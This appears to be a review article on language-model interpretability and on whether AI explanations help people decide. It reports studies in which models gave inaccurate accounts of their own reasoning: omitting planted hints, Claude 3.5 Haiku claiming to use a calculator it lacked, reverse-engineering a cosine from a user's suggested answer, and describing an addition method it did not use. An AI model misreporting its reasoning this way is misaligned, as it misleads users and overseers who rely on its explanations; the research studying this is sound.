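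The strongest evidence that interpretable models still sacrifice some accuracy comes from large networks trained in advance on many tables. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) describes these networks as the most accurate tabular models, although they were limited to smaller datasets and were not truly interpretable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) is one attempt to make them interpretable. Training time can be another drawback of interpretable models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce the sparsest models took significantly longer to train.

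A model that is readable in theory can also be hard to understand in practice. Some additive models include a surface for each important pair of inputs, and Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that these surfaces are often too irregular for people to check against what they know. Koike restricted each surface to a simple bump. On six datasets, the resulting models were about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted surfaces.

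Readable models often seem to lose little or no accuracy on tabular data, but the loss varies too much between datasets to give a general rule. A hospital or bank can measure the difference by training both kinds of model on its own records. If the readable one does as well, there is little reason to use the other and explain it afterwards. If it misses more cases of sepsis, the hospital has to weigh the harm to those patients against the value of being able to check the model.

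Nobody has that choice with large language models. A word's effect in a text depends on the words around it. "Bad" counts against a film in one review but in its favour in another, where it follows "not", so a separate curve for each word would be useless. Adding a surface for each pair of words would not help much, because the meaning of a passage can depend on hundreds of words at once. Neural networks generally do best where data is plentiful, as it is for text, and no model that a person could read through comes close to a modern chatbot at writing, programming or answering questions. Anyone who wants to explain these systems therefore has to start from the existing networks.

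## Can anyone tell how a language model reached its answer?

A user can ask a chatbot how it reached an answer, or read the reasoning it wrote before answering. A researcher with access to the network can instead study the calculations that produced each word. The model's own account is easy to get and to read, but experiments show that it can omit something that changed the answer. Studies of the internals have revealed such omissions and, for some short questions, shown how the model actually reached its answer. Nobody can yet do this routinely for the long answers that people use at work.

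### Reasoning written before the answer

Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on all the text before it, including what the model has already written. So when a model writes out a chain of thought before it answers, that reasoning can affect the answer, much as the figures a person jots down during a long multiplication affect the result.

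The reasoning may still leave out what decided the answer, because the model also draws on the original question as it writes each token. Suppose a doctor describes a patient to a chatbot and adds, "I think it's lupus." The remark can make "lupus" a likelier answer without appearing anywhere in the reasoning. It can also shape the reasoning, so that the model lists the symptoms that fit lupus and omits the others. Even if every sentence in the reasoning were true, the doctor would not learn from it that the model was largely repeating the doctor's own opinion.

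An explanation that the user requests afterwards is weaker evidence, because it comes too late to have affected the answer. The model writes it as new text, which may sound sensible whether or not it matches the earlier calculation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, points out that models learn to explain things by imitating explanations in their training data. They learn to do things by a different process, the gradual adjustment of their weights, and nothing ensures that their explanations match what they do.

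Researchers can test whether a chain of thought matters by changing it before the model answers. Lanham and colleagues (2023) did this with Claude models by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes and rewording it, according to *Lie to Me* (2026). *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that models could still reach the right answer after such changes. In those cases the model did not need everything it had written, or perhaps it corrected the inserted mistake without mentioning it. If the answer changes, the test shows that the text affected it, but something missing from the text may have affected it too.

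### Planted hints

Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that superficial cues in a question could determine a model's answer, while the chain of thought justified the answer on other grounds. One such cue is a set of worked examples in which the correct option is always A. Experimenters who plant a cue know part of the true explanation in advance, which is very rare in research on a model's reasoning.

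In the usual version of this experiment, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint such as "a professor thinks the answer is C". Among the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, they count how many chains of thought mention using the hint. Some switches happen by chance, because models' answers vary from run to run. Suppose 240 answers out of 1,000 switch to the hinted option, and 40 of those would have switched anyway. The hint then accounts for about 200 switches. If 60 chains of thought mention using the hint, the disclosure rate is about 30% (60 of 200), compared with 25% (60 of 240) without the correction for chance.

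In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this method to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. The models rarely disclosed the hints that had influenced them, according to *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026). *Lie to Me* describes a study in which three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than ordinary models, although the study tested only hints that invited the model to agree with the user.

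Other work suggests that no single faithfulness rate describes a model. According to research reviewed in *Lie to Me*, faithfulness depends on how the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning interact. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) finds that the rate also depends on where a cue about someone's preferences appears and how the model receives it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) finds that a reasoning model's chain of thought and its final answer can differ in faithfulness. This matters because many products show users only the answer or a summary of the reasoning.

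These rates are all averages over many questions. FaithCoT-Bench, which Shen and colleagues published in 2026, instead tests whether an individual chain of thought is faithful.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models without planted hints, which are artificial. One sign of unfaithful reasoning is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions. If it answers yes when a user asks whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the user swaps the rivers, at least one answer is wrong. If it also changes its argument to support each yes, the argument probably did not produce the answer. Reasoning models did better than others on such tests but were still not entirely faithful.

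Some researchers object that the hint experiments set the wrong standard. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, which *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* cites, argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. Every explanation leaves out most causes, and an incomplete one can be accurate as far as it goes. But an explanation defeats its purpose if it omits something that would greatly change how the reader judges the answer. The doctor who suggested lupus would judge the answer quite differently if they knew how much their suggestion had influenced it.

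### Tasks too hard to do without writing

Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, replied in 2025 that a chain of thought may be highly informative even when it is "unfaithful" in the sense of these experiments. Their argument is strongest for tasks that a model cannot do without writing. Using a hint in a multiple-choice question takes almost no work, because the model only has to favour one letter. But the model passes information through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, which limits how many steps it can carry out before it has to write something down. If a task such as a long proof needs more steps than that, the intermediate results have to appear in the text, where a reader can check them.

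This makes written reasoning more useful for the problems people most need help with, but it applies only to the steps the model has to write down. A model that values a company over several pages may need to write out its arithmetic, and an accountant could follow every line. It would not need to write that it chose an optimistic growth rate because the user had hoped for a high price, so that reason could be as hidden as any hint.

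A 2026 experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin supports the idea that models can settle easy matters before they write anything. They trained probes, small programs that predict something from a network's internal signals. Probes that read those signals before the first word of reasoning were about as good at predicting whether the model would use a hint as a language model that read the whole chain of thought. Probes that read the signals after the reasoning were better than that language model. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, which reports these results, is about the gap between what a model represents internally and what it expresses.

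A probe shows that a network contains certain information, but not how the network uses it. Tests that alter a model's text don't show this either. The linguists Parcalabescu and Frank said in 2024 that such tests measure whether outputs are consistent with one another. To find out how a model reached an answer, researchers have to trace the calculation.

### How researchers trace a calculation

A model's strategies are encoded in the billions of computations it performs for every word, according to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of its research. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) present the method behind that research in *Circuit Tracing*. The method starts by looking for parts of the network that a person can understand.

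The obvious candidates are neurons, the small computing units that make up much of each layer. But many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network to reproduce the output of the first network's neurons from a different set of units. Researchers call these units "features", though they are internal signals and not the inputs that LIME and SHAP score. Training minimises

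reconstruction error + λ · (penalty for active features)

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. The penalty forces the second network to describe any piece of text with few features, and many of those features turn out to match a recognisable idea. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which typically a hundred or so were active at each token. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it.

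They then put the features in place of the neurons to make a "replacement model". It is an imperfect copy. On a small test model, the best version predicted the same next token as the original for 50% of a set of prompts that excluded the easiest ones. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add a correction for the remaining errors. They also hold fixed the network's attention, which moves information from one token to another. The input to any feature *t* is then a simple sum over everything that feeds into it:

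h<sub>t</sub> = Σ<sub>s</sub> a<sub>s</sub> · w<sub>s→t</sub>

Here a<sub>s</sub> is how active an earlier feature *s* is, and w<sub>s→t</sub> is the strength of its connection to *t*. Each term is the influence of one feature on another, and together the terms form an "attribution graph" that leads from the words of the prompt to the next token of the answer. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Software removes the weak ones, which typically cuts the number of points in the graph tenfold and loses about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains. What remains often has hundreds of points and tens of thousands of connections, so the researchers group related features by hand.

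The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers change features inside the original and watch the output. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". A weaker path led directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, taken from a similar question about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento".

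SHAP could have scored the words "Dallas" and "capital", but it could not have revealed the intermediate step, because the word "Texas" is not in the question. The swap also gives the kind of contrastive explanation Miller says people want. The model answered Austin rather than Sacramento because its internal signals represented Texas rather than California.

Changing a network is still a rough test. Some changes worked only when researchers made the new signals several times stronger than they would naturally be. Others had no effect even though the graph predicted one. Lindsey and colleagues infer that the features and connections they found are only part of the mechanism.

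### How a model adds 36 and 59

Haiku answered 95 when the researchers asked it for 36 + 59. Its features worked along two paths at once. One path estimated the size of the sum by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60, which gave something near 92. The other found only the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the two results gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

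The researchers then asked the model how it got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but it did not appear in the graph. When the researchers traced the answer again within this conversation, they found the same two paths.

They also tested the table entry for 6 and 9, which was active in some surprising places. In one list of academic references, the model had to fill in the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. It added 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, to get 1995. When the researchers swapped the entry for the one that adds 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as it should if the model was using the table.

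The schoolbook account can teach a child addition, and anyone can use it to check the sum, but it is much less useful for predicting when the model will fail. A person who carries digits may forget to carry one. A model that estimates the size of the sum and looks up its last digit would presumably make its own kind of mistake, such as giving an answer that ends in the right digit but is wrong by ten.

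The same team found a more worrying case when they asked Haiku to solve a problem step by step. One step required the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot calculate directly, and the next multiplied the result by 5. In one version, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, although it did not have one, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. In another, the user mentioned having worked out the final answer by hand as 4. The model then wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the graph showed that it had got this figure by working backwards from 4, since 0.8 times 5 is 4. When the researchers varied the user's suggestion, the chain of thought changed to reach each new answer. On an easier problem that needed the square root of 64, the model calculated 8 whatever the user suggested.

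This is in effect a hint experiment in which the researchers could observe how the hint affected the model. It shows that one model can write both faithful and unfaithful reasoning, depending here on whether it could do the calculation. The method could not show why the model used the hint, because that depends on attention, which the researchers had held fixed. They also chose the problem with a good idea of what they would find.

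A medical example is closer to what users might want. The researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain on the right side of her abdomen, and asked Haiku which other symptom to check for. It suggested visual disturbances. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the word was not in the prompt. The pregnancy contributed most to activating them, followed by the blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite instead. That symptom fits a disorder of the bile ducts or gallbladder, which the model's features had also represented as a possible diagnosis.

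Another patient was a tired, breathless man with swollen ankles. Haiku suggested asking about chest pain, which it wrote could be a sign of a life-threatening heart condition. The researchers could not tell from the graph whether that danger had influenced the suggestion, or whether Haiku had weighed one diagnosis against another. A doctor reading Haiku's explanation would not have known about this doubt.

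### Are single neurons readable after all?

By 2025, many researchers had become disappointed with learned features. Different teams that mapped the same model got different results, according to *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a 2026 overview. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might also respond to vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to unrelated text. For practical tasks such as detecting lies, the maps generally did no better than simpler methods.

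Several groups have since gone back to studying neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed that describing a model's calculations in terms of neurons can be as sparse as describing them in terms of learned features. Sparsity had been a main reason for using features. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), arguing that researchers had misread the evidence on whether neurons mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata had earlier helped to establish the view that they do.

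The best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata thinks it detects a V shape, which both have. Other neurons seem to start responding to related things during training. One first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The result looks arbitrary to anyone who has not followed the neuron's training.

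Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative signals, counted separately) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an earlier project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but that was in a different model, GPT-2 XL, and *I Can See Everything*, a review of the reactions to the essay, warns against comparing the two figures directly. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons have one main meaning, which is a fairer comparison with the 2023 figure. The neurons have not changed, so the rise must come from better tools, a different standard for "one meaning", or both.

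Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too loose and that several of the examples still mix concepts. He called the essay "not a significant update to the big picture", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Cammarata presents the essay's claim as a working hypothesis and accepts that the percentages depend on what counts as one thing and how many of a neuron's weaker responses are included.

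Two studies in November gave the idea firmer support. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, reports that neurons are sparse, that short descriptions can capture what they do, and that researchers can predict when they will respond. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), who worked separately in a research programme at Anthropic, looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the Bible. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

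This is encouraging, mainly because researchers may be able to study a network directly instead of first building an imperfect copy of it. But knowing what each neuron does only partly explains an answer. Shone and Dunlap found that changing a fact usually meant changing many neurons, although most of them represented something related to the fact. Nanda also worries about completeness, since two neurons with harmless meanings might together do something that neither description would suggest. Nobody can yet rule this out for a whole model.

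### From a finding to an explanation someone can use

The first obstacle is coverage. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the successes they published explain only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Each graph also explains only a single token, such as "Austin", whereas a doctor or programmer may get several pages of advice from a model far more capable than Haiku, a lightweight model released in 2024. A follow-up on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread narrows one gap by adding attention to the graphs, but it still lists many open questions about how attention works. An agent that works for hours produces far more text and many more decisions to trace, and any report it writes at the end is again an account given afterwards.

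Training the second network also takes considerable money and effort, and a developer has to do it separately for each model it studies, though it can then use the result for many prompts. Neurons are already part of the model, so using them avoids this training. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues had already noted that neurons could replace learned features at that stage and still give useful results. Either method requires access to the model's internals, which companies do not normally give to customers who use a model over the internet. A hospital that buys such a service would depend on the supplier to do the analysis or to let an outside expert do it.

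Explaining a model's answer may come to require less expert labour. People have had to label features, group them and decide which tests to run, and even learning the software for viewing the graphs takes time. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) has a language model sort the 50 most influential features for a prompt into named groups. The researchers tell it to ignore features that concern only grammar, reasoning that these do not describe a meaning. This would save many hours, but it uses one language model to explain another, and the labels can be plausible without being right, which is why DARPA, in its AI Forge programme, wants automatic explanations to be verified. Changing the features and watching the output remains the best available check, since a wrong label should lead to wrong predictions about how the output will change.

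Even a faithful and complete graph would need translating, because few doctors could use a diagram of several hundred features. Most would probably want to know which findings counted, what else the model had considered and whether their own remark about lupus had swayed it. A doctor can test the effect of the remark without seeing the model's internals, by asking again in a new conversation without mentioning lupus and checking whether the diagnosis changes. Repeating both versions a few times would help to separate the effect of the remark from chance. This is a small version of the hint experiment, and it does not rely on the model to report what influenced it.

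Specialised tools based on neurons may reach users before full explanations do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked out neurons that could detect harmful text. These generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviour that additional training had hidden in a model. A company could use such a tool to check a system before its staff rely on it, without showing them explanations of individual answers.

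Research on a system's internals can also improve a user's mental model of it. When the researchers asked Haiku to name a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he did not write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it replied that it could not name one with confidence. Its features for "can't answer" were active by default, and features for familiar names suppressed them. Karpathy's name was apparently familiar enough to suppress them even though the model lacked the answer. When the researchers weakened the familiarity features enough, the model declined to answer.

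This finding suggests taking particular care over obscure details about famous people, which users can do without understanding a diagram. Developers would have to check whether it also holds for newer models. Users might learn the same lesson by collecting a model's mistakes, but the mechanism explains the pattern, and developers could warn users about it before they see any errors.

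## Do explanations help people and AI decide better together?

Researchers usually test whether explanations help by comparing people who make the same kind of decision alone, with an AI's advice, or with the advice and an explanation. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reports one such test, in which people chose between two answers using real-world data. The AI's predictions tended to help them, but explaining the predictions made no particular difference.

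The effect of an explanation is the difference in results between people who get AI advice with an explanation and people who get the advice without one. Comparing explained advice with no advice mixes the effect of the explanation with the effect of the advice. Researchers also need to know how accurate the AI is alone, because a person working with the AI can do better than a person alone and still do worse than the AI alone.

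### Switching to right advice and keeping right answers

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposes two measures of how people use AI advice, because a change in a team's overall accuracy doesn't show this. Each participant first answers alone, then sees the advice and may change the answer.

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ cases where the person was wrong and the advice right

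relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ cases where the person was right and the advice wrong

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a perfect user would score 1 on each. They leave out cases where the person and the AI agree from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice or would have given that answer anyway.

The researchers tested the measures on 199 online workers, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or invented. The AI was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers picked 16 reviews on which it was right half the time, so that everyone would see plenty of wrong advice. One group saw only the AI's verdict. The other also saw the words that had most influenced the verdict, highlighted by LIME. With the highlights, people switched to right advice in 39% of the relevant cases, compared with 30% without them. They kept their own right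 answers in 69% of the relevant cases, compared with 72% without the highlights, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Schemmer and colleagues read this as a real improvement, since people who had simply become more obedient would also have given up more of their right answers. But they describe the group without highlights more favorably than its results justify. Those people switched to right advice 30% of the time and to wrong advice 28% of the time, so they could hardly tell the two apart. With highlights the rates were 39% and 31%. That is better, but the rise in switching to right advice was only just significant, and the final accuracy of the two groups (56% and 54%) did not differ significantly. Neither group did significantly better than its members had done alone. People score only slightly above chance on this task, so they had little knowledge with which to judge an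 explanation.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people who saw example cases switched to right advice more often than people who saw which features mattered, but kept their own right answers less often than people who saw no explanation. Both estimates were very imprecise.

### When people and AI are equally accurate

Most of the early experiments that seemed to show explanations help used an AI that was much better at the task than the participants. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight such studies, and in every one the AI would have done better alone. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time, the AI 87% and the two together 75%. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people accept more of its advice will raise the team's score, even a nonsensical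 explanation.

The researchers therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as an average person, so that people would gain nothing by accepting its answers blindly. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks. In two, workers judged whether a review of a beer or a book was positive, with help from an AI that was right 84% of the time. The third used logic questions from the American law school admission test, on which the AI scored 65% and people about 67%. Workers got feedback after every answer and a bonus for high scores. The main comparison was also stricter than usual, because workers who got no explanations saw the AI's confidence as well as its answer.

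When the AI gave advice with a confidence figure, people and the AI together did better than either alone on all three tasks. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% with this advice. Adding explanations did not measurably improve the results. Highlighting the words behind the AI's answer gave 88% on the reviews, and neither arguments for both possible answers nor explanations written by a person did significantly better than the confidence figure.

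The average combined two effects that largely cancelled out. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because people accepted more of its advice in both cases. With book reviews, however, highlighting the AI's reasons raised accuracy by 5% on the cases the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspect that most people could spot those mistakes unaided, and so learned to discount the AI. They made this guess after seeing the results, but if it is right, explanations are most useful to people who can already spot the AI's mistakes without them.

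People rated the AI's help more highly than their scores justified. In the beer group, 70% of those who saw explanations written by a person called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. The gap was wider for the logic questions, at 63% against 45%. A company that relied only on a staff survey would therefore overestimate how much the explanations helped.

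*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyses these data by comparing the workers' results with those of an ideal decision-maker. The workers fell considerably short. Only a modest part of the shortfall came from relying on the AI too much or too little overall, and most of it came from failing to distinguish the cases where they should rely on the AI from those where they should not. Advising them to be more sceptical or more trusting would therefore have helped them little.

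### Results from many experiments

*Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites a meta-analysis that found no significant difference in people's decisions when AI advice came with explanations.

The largest pooled analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covers a broader question than whether explanations help. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, the researchers divided each difference in performance by how much individual performance varied. On the resulting scale, called Hedges' *g*, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

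| Comparison | Average effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better partner | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| … where people were the better partner | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
| … where the AI was the better partner | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| … where people saw an explanation | −0.25 | −0.43 to −0.06 |
| … where people saw no explanation | −0.21 | −0.41 to −0.01 |

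AI help improved people's performance on average, but people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. Including explanations made no significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers focus less on explanations and more on who is better at the task, what kind of task it is and how to divide the work.

That advice goes a little further than the evidence. The analysis mostly compares different experiments, and those with explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as using harder tasks. "Explanation" covers everything from a highlighted word to a paragraph of reasons, and if some kinds help while others harm, the average effect could be near zero. The researchers suspect that explanations work differently with different kinds of AI, but they had too few studies to check. Still, the analysis is strong evidence against the idea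 that adding just any explanation will improve a team.

The relative skill of the partners mattered far more. One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design and an equally accurate AI (73%) on two tasks, with opposite results. People recognised birds 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so the pair did better than either partner alone. They recognised fake hotel reviews only 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it. If so, the generalists whom MAI-DxO outperformed would struggle to correct it.

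The type of task mattered too. Teams fell furthest short of the stronger partner working alone when they chose among set options. They did slightly better than the stronger partner when they created something, such as a text or an image, but that gain rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance. Most AI use at work now involves writing and programming, which the tasks in these experiments represent poorly.

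### Written reasons from language models

Language models can produce explanations in fluent prose, which ought to be easier to follow than highlighted words. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested both forms on 47 trained tutors and 48 online workers. Participants judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, meaning sincere and directed at effort rather than ability. GPT-4 supplied a verdict, sometimes with a written reason, highlighted phrases or both. Every participant worked under every condition, and the researchers fixed the AI's accuracy at 80%.

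Written reasons made people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. Among the tutors, wrong verdicts led to a wrong answer 75% of the time, up from 66%, and tutors failed to follow right verdicts 16% of the time, down from 21%. Highlighting had no significant effect on either rate. Neither form of explanation significantly changed overall accuracy, and no group reached the 80% that GPT-4 achieved alone. Reading the reasons also increased the time tutors spent on each case, from about 6 seconds with a bare verdict to 10 seconds.

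*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern for an AI that uses several kinds of data. Plain-language explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each kind of data. But people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (38%) than without (40%). Appropriate reliance rose because people accepted more advice and most of it was good. According to the study, the gain should not be read as a sign that people could tell right advice from wrong.

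How people use an explanation may also depend on how they already feel about the system. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants who felt more inclined to rely on an AI used its explanations slightly more often, while those who used the underlying evidence felt less inclined to rely on it. The study can't establish whether using the evidence made people more sceptical or whether they looked for it because they were already sceptical.

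### Teams that beat both partners

Teams of people and AI sometimes do better than either alone, and two studies from 2026 help to explain when. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) assumed that a person who agrees with the AI always keeps the shared answer, so that only disagreements matter. For the team to be more accurate than the AI alone, the person must then correct more of the AI's errors than they add. They must also switch to right advice more often than to wrong advice, or the team will be no more accurate than the person alone.

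They applied this to seven studies in which clinicians made an initial diagnosis, saw the AI's advice and then made a final decision. The last two columns of the table show Schemmer and colleagues' measures, calculated from the published counts. All figures are percentages.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Switched to right advice | Kept own right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
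| Knee injuries on MRI | 76 | 80 | 77 | 16 | 91 |
| Heart traces | 59 | 70 | 66 | 41 | 86 |
| Risk of bleeding in the gut | 73 | 83 | 78 | 37 | 85 |
| Inflammation of the small bowel | 78 | 81 | 80 | 34 | 85 |
| Activity of ulcerative colitis | 83 | 80 | 84 | 34 | 78 |
| Spinal fractures on X-rays | 79 | 78 | 88 | 81 | 90 |
| Growths in the large bowel | 77 | 73 | 80 | 77 | 64 |

The teams beat both the clinicians alone and the AI alone in the last three studies, the three where the clinicians started out more accurate than the AI. That matches the pooled results. In all seven studies, the clinicians improved on their first answers.

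Campagner and colleagues describe the four failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI erodes people's willingness to correct it. But the clinicians in those studies kept 85% to 91% of their right answers when the AI was wrong. The counts suggest that they did worse than the AI because they also kept most of their wrong answers when it was right. The radiologists reading knee scans, for example, kept a right answer against wrong advice 202 times and a wrong answer against right advice 238 times. A better AI makes it harder for the first number to exceed the second, however willing people are to correct it.

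The analysis did not separate the effect of explanations, and five of the studies used a simulated AI. The X-ray study, which had the largest gain, involved only seven orthopaedists and 12 images.

The other study, *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), followed 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with AI agents built on language models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On one type of question, the players agreed on an answer, saw two agents' answers, confidence and reasons, and then gave a final answer. The players' first answers were right 43% of the time, and their final answers were right 82% of the time. An agent picked at random was right 59% of the time, and the better agent for each question would have been right 78% of the time.

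This is a striking gain, and part of it could not have appeared in an experiment with only two possible answers. In 5.5% of cases, the team reached the right answer although neither the players nor the agents had it at first. But the organisers had asked for questions on which people and AI would fail differently, which made teamwork more useful than usual. Quiz players can probably also recognise many answers they could not recall, so they could check the AI's answers in a way that a radiologist looking at an unclear scan cannot.

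The players seldom mentioned the agents' reasons. One of the researchers reviewed recordings of the discussions and attributed only 4% of revised answers to an explanation, compared with 55% to agreement between agents and 35% to the players' own knowledge. Coherent reasoning and a good grasp of the question were among the best signs that an agent was right, but players tended to favor explanations that quoted the question or echoed its wording. Using specific evidence from the question was the only quality that both attracted players and indicated a right answer. No team played without explanations, so the study can't show how much they contributed overall.

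On the other type of question, an agent could answer for the team without asking anyone. Players could control it only by muting it beforehand, which is closer to how people delegate work to agents. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their agents on, and those eight got 79% of the gain available to someone with perfect foresight. They mostly judged an agent by its recent accuracy. However, 73% of mutings came too late, usually after the agent had already lost points.

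Another option is to let software decide who does what. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an image-sorting system that estimated whether it or a person was more likely to be right about each image, and passed the person only the images they were more likely to get right. Together they were right 84% of the time, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. People didn't have to read explanations or weigh advice. However, only three of the experiments in the analysis divided the work in advance, and their average gain could be due to chance.

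### Do people accept too much advice or too little?

Researchers disagree about whether over-reliance or under-reliance is more common, partly because they count mistakes differently. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, tutors who saw only GPT-4's verdict went wrong on 66% of the cases where it was wrong and 21% of the cases where it was right. The rate of over-reliance was therefore about three times the rate of under-reliance, but under-reliance caused more mistakes in total. Each set of 20 cases contained 4 wrong verdicts and 16 right ones, so the tutors made about 2.6 mistakes per set by agreeing with wrong advice and 3.3 by rejecting right advice.

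Even the 66% is misleading, because the same tutors got 52% of those cases wrong without AI. The cases GPT-4 got wrong were hard for people too, so the AI can account for at most about 14 points of the tutors' "over-reliance". Schemmer and colleagues' measures avoid this problem by recording each person's initial answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) finds limited agreement on how to measure reliance, and its comparison of terms shows that when someone rightly switches to the AI's answer, some researchers call it "correct AI reliance" and others "beneficial over-reliance".

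When people see the advice also matters. Those who answered before seeing it mostly erred by ignoring it. This was true of the hotel reviewers, the quiz players and the clinicians in six of the seven studies; the exception was clinicians looking for growths in the large bowel. Committing to an answer may make people reluctant to give it up, and Schemmer and colleagues cite research suggesting that answering first reduces over-reliance. Most software at work shows its advice straight away. A nurse who opens a chart and finds a COMPOSER alert has not recorded her own opinion, so studies in which people answer first probably understate how readily she would accept a wrong alert.

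### How the experiments differ from real work

Most participants were online workers, who earned a few cents for each right answer. People with so little at stake may skim an explanation that a doctor would read carefully, which would make explanations look less useful than they are. Online workers also know less about the subject, which could make them easier to persuade and make explanations look more harmful than they are. The few comparisons with professionals are inconclusive. Chen and colleagues' tutors rejected more advice than the online workers did, both good and bad, and ended up less accurate. But the tutors were 22 years old on average and, without help, were no better at the task than the online workers. In the pooled analysis, teams that included experts fell short of the better partner by the same average amount as other teams, though the estimate for experts was less certain.

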